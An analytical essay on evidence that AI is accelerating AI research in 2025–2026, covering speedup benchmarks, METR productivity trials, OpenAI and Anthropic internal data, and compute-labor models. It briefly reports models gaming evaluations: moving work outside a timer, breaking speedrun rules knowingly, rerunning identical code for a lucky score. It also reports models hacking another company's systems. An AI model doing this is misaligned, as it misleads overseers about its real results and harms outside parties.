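Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave most of its new models the same exercise. Each model received a program that trains a small language model on a CPU, and had to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model could rewrite and time the code any number of times. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

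In June 2026 Anthropic found that earlier runs had used whichever processor the cloud service assigned, and repeated the test on a single type of processor, with about 30 trials per model. Opus 4 scored 4, Mythos Preview 61 and its successor, Mythos 5, 70. The retest therefore confirmed the 15-fold improvement over the first year, but the next model added only 14%. Opus 4.8 scored 33, well below the model before it, because it usually stopped after one round of further optimization and judged the result good enough.

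Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview exploited the timer in some trials by moving the computation outside the timed part of the program, so the timer recorded little more than a lookup. The company left those trials out of the average.

Anthropic warns that a 52-fold speedup on this program does not mean it can train its own models 52 times faster, because the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison with a person is also loose, since the fourfold speedup is what a researcher reaches in less than a day, and the figures don't include what the same researcher could do in a week. Anthropic does have estimates for longer human effort on another test, where the task is to speed up a kernel, a short routine that does one heavily used calculation on a chip. It estimates that a person would need one hour for a fourfold speedup, eight hours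 for 200-fold and 40 hours for 300-fold. Going from 200-fold to 300-fold, a further gain of 1.5 times, thus takes 32 hours, four times as long as all the earlier gains combined.

People have already spent many hours improving the code for frontier training runs, so further gains are hard for a model to find. A contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible illustrates this difficulty. People and software had already cut the record to 1.98 seconds. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable cut it to 1.828 seconds, a gain of 7.6%, while Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 could not improve on it. Fable also broke the spirit of the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade much of its work to find the real gain.

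### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. This made one of Gemini's important kernels 23% faster, which shortened the frontier model's training by 1%.

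Amdahl's law explains the gap between the two percentages. If the kernel did 23% more work per second, it must have taken about 5% of training time, so even an instant kernel would have saved only about 5%. The 23% gain was over methods that experts had designed, so the baseline was strong. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

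This was a working example of the loop, because Gemini models helped shorten the training of later Gemini models. But it would take 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. The system had a much larger effect on labor, which was already getting cheaper. It cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

AI code tuning may help experiments more than final runs. Engineers have good reason to spend weeks tuning code for a run that will occupy thousands of chips for months, but much less reason to tune code for a test they will run once. If AI can tune that code at almost no cost, the savings could be well above 1%. Google Cloud says that the payments company Klarna doubled its training speed with AlphaEvolve. One would expect a larger gain like this if the starting code was less optimized, although Google is promoting a product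 here. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for a frontier laboratory's experiments. Any saving loosens the constraint on the next generation only if useful experiments grow by less in the meantime, which is the condition that γ must exceed φ.

### Choosing the next step

A laboratory can also save compute by skipping uninformative experiments. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment on real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers and Claude worked on open-ended problems, such as diagnosing why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the session back, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November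 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

These figures don't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose these moments on the basis that the researcher had gone wrong. Suppose two researchers with equally good judgment choose their steps independently. If we keep only the moments when the first researcher chose worse than their own median, the second will have made the better choice 75% of the time.

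Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. (An equally good colleague would win 25% of the time against the better half of someone's choices.) On these figures, the model would win more than half the time overall only if detours outnumbered strong moves by about two to one. If one decision in ten were a detour, it would win about 24% of the time.

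Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased toward Claude. The low score shows that the judge doesn't always prefer a model's answer, though it could still have a milder preference. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same judge scored them on the same moments, and it suggests real improvement in five months. It is still imprecise because, with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

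Researchers generally don't know when they are about to take a detour, which is when better suggestions could still help a lot. They would have to ask for a suggestion at every step and recognize the good ones, which takes much the same judgment that the model is supposed to supply. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the test gives no estimate of how many experiments they would have avoided.

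Outside testers found the same weakness in longer work. One group gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution rested on five key insights. The model found four of them, while Opus 4.6 found two. The group estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it was short of time, and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and was overconfident in its conclusions. The group added that the problem was unusually easy to automate, with quick and clear feedback.

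METR's assessment of a later model, published in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, suggests the same thing. The model was much better than earlier models at speeding up the training of a small language model, possibly because Anthropic had trained it on similar tasks. It remained below expert level at open-ended research and at weighing conceptual arguments. METR suspects that much of real AI research gives sparser and more expensive feedback than such tests, and so relies more on foresight.

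Poor judgment can also waste chips. After one optimization task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. Each measurement took microseconds, so the waste hardly mattered. The same habit would waste a lot of compute if each experiment took a thousand chips for a day.

### Advances that depend on scale

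Even a cheap and well-chosen small experiment is useful only if its result holds for large models. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents design their own experiments on an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiments measured how much of the gap could be closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

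Some people argue that the most valuable advances are especially hard to find at small scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, divides past advances into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. It draws on experiments by a University of Chicago team with a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a tenth of the full model's size. The team combined three techniques that help at every scale. One keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, one encodes word order, and one reduces the traffic between a chip and its memory. Together they let the model predict text just as accurately with about 3.5 times less compute.

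The transformer, by contrast, gave the same gain at large scale as using 10 to 50 times as much compute, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to advances that depend on scale. Small tests can miss such advances. Multi-query attention, for example, saves memory, which was hardly a concern for the small models on which researchers first tried it in 2019 but became important as models grew.

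Josephson concludes that a laboratory with limited compute would miss the biggest advances. Davidson points out that progress continued while frontier-scale experiments became scarcer, but Josephson thinks this overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. At a leading company, they may use hundreds of top-end chips, which could be enough to reveal an advance that depends on scale. If so, the smallest useful experiment has grown along with the models.

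But the evidence for the 99% is thin. The team sorted many of the advances by reading the literature rather than testing them at several sizes. It also left out everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, where researchers often use smaller models and run more experiments.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models at several sizes to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Reversing individual improvements in a small transformer accounted for less than a factor of 10. They then compared transformers with the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, using models of between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach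 a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gave a factor of about 77. By contrast, the post-2017 transformer improvements that they tested gave about the same gain at every size.

The other large gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake. An influential 2020 rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text put too little into text. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models used to derive the rule. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the corrected rule, published in 2022, gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. Measured in doublings, this correction and the transformer account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that they could reconstruct. That total relies on long extrapolations from very small models.

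Researchers may not need large models to find an advance whose benefit depends on scale. The transformer was already far ahead of the LSTM in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and its lead visibly grew with model size. Someone who compared the two designs at several small sizes, instead of one, could have predicted much of what happened later. Such extrapolation is risky, however. The 2020 rule was also based on extrapolating a trend among smaller models, and it was wrong. None of these tests measured whether AI can extrapolate more reliably than people do.

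The experiments also suggest that many small discoveries will add up to less than expected. In small runs, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, but multiplying the separate gains from each improvement gave an estimate of 21.7 times. An AI system that tests thousands of ideas one at a time would overestimate its progress in the same way, and would need further experiments to find out which ideas work together.

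### Whether developers really work faster

The coding and research tests above score what a model produces. Measuring how much time people save by working with one is harder, because they are poor judges of their own speed. The best-known evidence is a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains it in detail. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own work on major open-source projects, most of them an hour or two long. They estimated how long each task would take, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

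AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, though the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. METR checked many possible explanations for the slowdown. For example, if developers had worked unusually hard without AI to beat the machine, the slowdown should have faded as the novelty wore off, but it didn't. Developers who said they had used AI as they normally would were slowed less than those who were experimenting with it, but they still did not get faster.

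The result is old for this field, but it is still a reason for caution about tests like Anthropic's. In May 2025, while the trial was running, Opus 4 already came close to the fourfold speedup that takes a skilled researcher half a day or more. The developers in the trial had slightly older models and worked on large projects whose standards they knew well and the AI did not. Strong results on a self-contained, automatically scored program evidently don't guarantee gains on such projects.

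METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The margins of error run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

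Both figures are probably too low, because the trial missed many of the cases where AI helps most. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusals more likely. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

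An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate the effect of this by giving more weight to the types of tasks and developers that seemed to benefit most. Under deliberately generous assumptions, it found a speedup of about 20%. That figure isn't an upper limit, because reweighting can't account for tasks that nobody submitted.

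Time per task was also becoming a poor measure. Developers who set an AI agent to work often turned to something else while they waited, and could not say how long the original task had taken. A developer running several agents at once might finish far more in a day even if no single task went faster. Some developers also chose different tasks when they had AI, or finished the same task with more tests and documentation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) takes the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially, but calls this kind of trial an unreliable way to measure the size of the speedup.

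People's own estimates are far higher. The median in a survey by METR (2026) was a threefold gain in speed, but METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added to their work. AI researchers may gain more than open-source developers because they write more new code and throw more of it away. These trials measure only the gain in labor.

METR is considering several replacements for the design. Shorter and better-paid trials should reduce refusals. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people might agree to take part, and the results would be noisier. METR also plans to rely more on records that developers already produce, such as code histories and transcripts of their sessions with AI.

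## What laboratories record and what their staff report

Trials compare individual tasks done with and without AI. A laboratory can also track changes across its whole research department, because its systems record what agents do, how many experiments run and how often people ask for help. In 2026 OpenAI published two sets of such figures, and Anthropic published estimates by its own staff. Both companies sell the tools they describe, and outsiders can't check most of the numbers.

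### Agents at OpenAI

Coding agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, spread through OpenAI's research organization within months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that before June the agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. A November sequel with the same title reports that the median researcher's usage in October cost $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. Usage at the 90th percentile cost $23,000 a day.

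Agents also need chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3, $2,400 would rent 50 chips for a day. OpenAI presumably pays much less than its list prices, but a laboratory that gets more labor from agents uses chips that could have run experiments.

OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks the agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

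How much labor this saves depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. At a success rate of 23%, people who delegate every such task finish only 7% faster than people who delegate none. At 46%, they finish 42% faster, and would finish 85% faster if checking took no time.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). This effect could be large because success varies so much between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If researchers had delegated only serving code at first, and then added monitoring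 until it made up 39% of the total, average success would have risen from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was, since OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating higher-level work than before.

The November report breaks success down further. The figures for technical questions and for environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

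| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The agents' best results do little to ease the compute bottleneck. An agent that monitors a training run saves a person work, but the run uses as many chips as before unless the agent finds a reason to stop it early. Better inference code, which runs finished models, could save chips directly during reinforcement learning, but agents fail at that work more often than at any other in the table.

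But unaided success is a strict standard, and an engineer may still write such code much faster with an agent's help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

### Fewer requests for help

The best evidence that a bottleneck has loosened at OpenAI concerns technical support. When experiments break, researchers often need help from the people who maintain the company's research software. Several teams used to hold office hours for this. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування* (2026) reports that daily requests in one of the main internal help channels have more than halved since January. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has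 taken over these requests.

This looks like a real change in how the laboratory works, because an agent's answer saves time for both the researcher who would have waited and the specialist who would have answered. But OpenAI has not published how long researchers used to wait, so the effect on the pace of research is unknown. The bottleneck was also expert labor, the kind a better model can most easily relieve.

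### More experiments and more chips

The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose through 2026. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly.

Growth in compute could explain much of the rise by itself. If a company triples its compute while doubling its research staff, each researcher has enough compute to run 50% more experiments of the same size. Researchers might also be running smaller experiments, or worse ones. To find out whether better models are loosening the compute bottleneck, OpenAI would have to track how many useful experiments it gets from a fixed amount of compute, and it has published no such figure.

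OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks diminish. An episode in the summer suggests that its researchers could already have used more chips than they had. In July, OpenAI found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026). The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research environment. On August 7 it restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

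Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. Chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. (These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips.) If labor had been the main constraint, many of the freed chips would probably have stood idle until people had time to prepare new experiments, but most were reassigned to other projects within days. The figures don't show how valuable that work was, and agents may have helped people prepare it quickly.

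OpenAI also chose to tighten a bottleneck when it paused. It had the chips and the agents to continue but decided that the work wasn't safe enough. Its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, through hiring and transfers, and grew faster after the July incident.

### What staff would give up

For the November report, OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. iXBT reports that 101 people responded.

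If a team would give up to 40% of its people to keep its agents, the remaining 60% with agents must be worth about as much as the full team without them, so each person would be doing about 1.67 times as much. The serial labor acceleration would be lower than that, because extra people are worth less than extra speed.

The two answers also suggest how much staff value compute relative to labor. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, losing 30% of compute does as much damage as losing 40% of labor if the exponents are about 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labor. Greenblatt guessed 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labor, so OpenAI's staff would consider compute a tighter constraint than he does. With the staff's exponents, research would go about 1.23 times as fast with the agents as without them.

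Two hypothetical questions are weak evidence for this. Respondents may have assumed that agents could replace missing colleagues but not missing chips, which would make people look less valuable than they are in ordinary research. Some may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none, which would understate AI's total value to them. The medians for the two questions may also reflect different people's views.

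Infobae reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This suggests that the newest model is worth more to them than one additional engineer, but it doesn't show how much the model speeds up their research.

### Who had the ideas

Research judgment has changed less than coding. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning still made up a minimal share. That measure probably understates the agents' part in planning, since a decision to drop an experiment can fit in one sentence while the code to run it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

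Interviews for the November report covered the main ideas behind two models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, and models only helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

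This is the most direct evidence from OpenAI that a better model might loosen the bottleneck in ideas, but it comes from a few people's recollections. Two models released two months apart are also too few to establish a trend. People may differ in how much credit they give a tool, and a researcher who talks to Codex all day will struggle to say where an idea began.

Staff still see clear weaknesses in the agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists research judgment, software quality and experiment planning among them, and adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Agents have also cut the time to test experimental tools from several days to one. If that lets people try more ideas without getting better at choosing between them, more weak ideas will compete for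 chips. One pretraining researcher claimed to have better judgment than the agents about which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

### From 2.5x to 12x at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about how productive its staff feel than about their daily activity. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card in early 2026, 16 employees estimated how much the model raised their productivity. The estimated increases ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. Without the highest estimate, the mean would have been about 2.2x.

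In March, 130 employees gave a median estimate of a 4x gain from Mythos Preview. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic thinks the real gain is somewhat lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from about the same time, put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic much lower, at around 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year. It predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview.

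By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If these multiples were true serial labor accelerations, Greenblatt's formula would give the following speedups for AI progress as a whole:

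| Model in use | Self-reported productivity | Implied overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.5x, mean of 16 people | 1.4x |
| Mythos Preview | 4x, median of 130 people | 1.8x |
| Mythos 5 | about 6x, informal polls | 2.1x |
| Unreleased model, October | about 12x, informal polls | 2.9x |

The reported gains grew by at least half with each step in the table. If staff exaggerated by the same factor every time, the true gain in labor also grew by at least half at each step, as the argument for larger gains per model requires. But the surveys are hard to compare because one figure is a mean and another a median, the samples differ greatly in size, and the later surveys were informal polls on the company's Slack. The people who use the newest internal model may also be those whose work benefits most from it.

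Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR calls the Slack votes very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

### The company's lower estimates

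Anthropic's estimates of its overall speedup are much lower than its staff's estimates of their own speedups. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview acknowledges that the model improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend, but attributes the extra improvement to factors other than AI-accelerated research. The company was less confident than for any earlier model that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) recounts that in the fall Anthropic put the overall speedup at 1.5x or more in the Opus 5.5 system card and at about 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 card. METR, which had access to data on unreleased models, later estimated 1.9x.

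A reported 12-fold productivity gain could be consistent with a 1.7-fold overall speedup if staff overstate their gains or if labor contributes less to progress than Greenblatt assumes. By Greenblatt's formula, a labor acceleration of 3.7 would be enough to produce the 1.7-fold speedup. A true 12-fold acceleration would produce the same speedup if labor's exponent were 0.29 instead of 0.55, which would mean the compute bottleneck is tighter than Greenblatt thinks. The surveys can't distinguish these cases because they cover only each respondent's own work.

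Timing may also explain part of the gap. The models Anthropic finished by the fall came from many months of research, which staff did mostly with weaker tools than the October model. During the spring and summer, staff reported gains of about four- to sixfold, which imply an overall speedup of 1.8x to 2.1x under the formula. That is close to the company's estimate, so the October polls don't by themselves prove that labor has reached a limit. If the polls are accurate and the formula is right, models finished in 2027 should show a larger speedup.

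Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's part in the work directly. Ghaffary reports that in August Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from almost nothing in January, and collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work. "Led" means only that Claude could do most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. Over 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time.

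These shares give a rough check on the 12-fold figure. If Claude helps with 90% of what staff do now, and they would need 12 times as long to do all of it without AI, then Claude must make the part it helps with about 13 times faster. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a METR researcher examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff held in January. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and individual time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. For the 12-fold figure to hold, the highest saving in January would have to be typical at Anthropic by October, which is possible with much better models. But the METR researcher regards these savings as a loose upper limit on true uplift and believes the real productivity gain is substantially lower.

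### METR's survey of technical workers

Some of the high self-reports reflect gains in speed rather than value. From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median reported gain in speed was 3x, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4x to 2x. METR suspects that people in Anthropic's surveys answer with speed in mind, which would inflate their figures by including jobs they would never have done by hand. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

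In an August 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed minor annoyances that people said they would normally have put off. Anthropic thinks these small fixes could add up to larger gains.

Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents put their uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x a year later. But around March 2025, METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed experienced developers down, although the trial involved different people. METR also examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could inspect published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

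The sample wasn't random. Many respondents came from METR's own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it approached by email answered. METR also asked what fraction of their value people would still produce without AI and, separately, how long the same work would take without it. The answers should have been roughly reciprocal, but they were noticeably inconsistent.

METR recommends that AI companies define value more carefully and, instead of asking the people doing the work, ask managers or productivity researchers, because they are closer to decisions about AI spending. Managers might also know how long finished code waits for chips, which AI researchers can easily leave out when they estimate their own speed.

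## The measured pace of model improvement and the dispute over its cause

Surveys can suggest how much faster a laboratory is working, but they don't measure its output. If AI has sped up research as a whole, models should be improving faster than before. In November 2026 METR published an analysis of Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text.

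### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an investigation that ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. According to a summary quoted by Mowshowitz, the data covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

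METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts models and tests on a single scale, where a model's expected score on a test depends on how far its capability exceeds the test's difficulty. Using tests of varying difficulty lets the index distinguish between weak models as well as strong ones, so it still works after models have mastered the older tests. Its points have no natural meaning, so "twice as fast" means only that the line through recent models rises twice as steeply as the line through earlier ones. METR found that the line for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as steeply since October 2025 as it had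 before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't cover all of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress at the time, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

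The index is also limited to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that software or a language model can grade these tasks, and that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Choosing which experiments to run is messy work, so a doubling on the index doesn't imply that models are getting better at it twice as fast.

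Some of the acceleration may also be older than October 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, fitted several curves to four public measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Those models arrived during METR's baseline period. If progress sped up during that period, comparing later progress with the period's average overstates the later acceleration.

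Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, a reading that is much harder to defend once the graph includes unreleased internal models. But including them is fair only if METR dated old and new models in the same way. If a company dated its older models by their release and its newest by the end of training, three months earlier, the last year would seem to contain 15 months of progress even at an unchanged pace.

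### METR's case for AI as the cause

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is a smaller share of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or a little under 40% of the present pace. Without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Based on Anthropic's figures for compute in pretraining and reinforcement learning, METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which counts against the obvious alternative explanation that Anthropic started to use much more of it. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Staff told METR that the speedup came mostly from AI assisting people, and that AI made few contributions entirely on its own.

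METR also looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. The finding is also consistent with a bottleneck that slows progress without preventing it, which is all that Amdahl's law predicts.

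Outsiders cannot examine the evidence for most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He wrote that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster.

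The redactions make the 80% harder to check than the 1.9. Anyone can compare the 1.9, at least roughly, with the scores of released models. The 80% is a judgment based on evidence that outsiders can't see, and Chan and Huamani report some disagreement even within METR's team.

There is some reason to prefer METR's judgment to Anthropic's earlier public statements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version. According to KSL, METR said that the public version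 understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

### Who bought the chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for only a minority of spending on R&D compute. These runs could therefore keep growing at the old rate while a company tested far more ideas.

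Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is probably what happened. In Greenblatt's formula, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, the research gained from one more chip is proportional to

(labor / compute)^0.55

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, this ratio rises and extra chips become more valuable because there are more ideas to test. If the price of chips stays constant, the company should add chips until the ratio returns to its old value, which takes K times as much compute. Research then goes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, with 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, coming from labor and 45% from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to extra compute, and the remaining 20% to everything else.

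METR's 80% figure implies that AI, together with any extra chips that came with it, raised the overall pace of progress to 1.72 times its earlier rate. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, they must have improved about 2.1 times as fast. With compute on its old trend, that would require labor to accelerate about 3.8 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the labor uplift needed for a doubling nearer to 10, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But if compute rises in step with labor, each needs to increase only 2.1 times. Without the extra chips, a 2.1-fold increase in labor would speed up algorithmic progress by 2.1^0.55, or about 1.5 times, and overall progress by only 1.33 times.

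Comments from Anthropic's researchers to METR fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about Tadepalli's post, relays several of them. One researcher described trying many more experiments at once. Another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code."

Tadepalli's assumption of a constant price is doubtful. If each further doubling makes extra compute more expensive, the company buys less of it and labor deserves more of the credit. The formula gives these results:

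| Rise in the cost of extra compute with each doubling | Compute the company uses when AI doubles labor | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00x | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5x | 1.40x | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5x | 1.23x | 81% | 64% |
| 4x | 1.16x | 85% | 68% |

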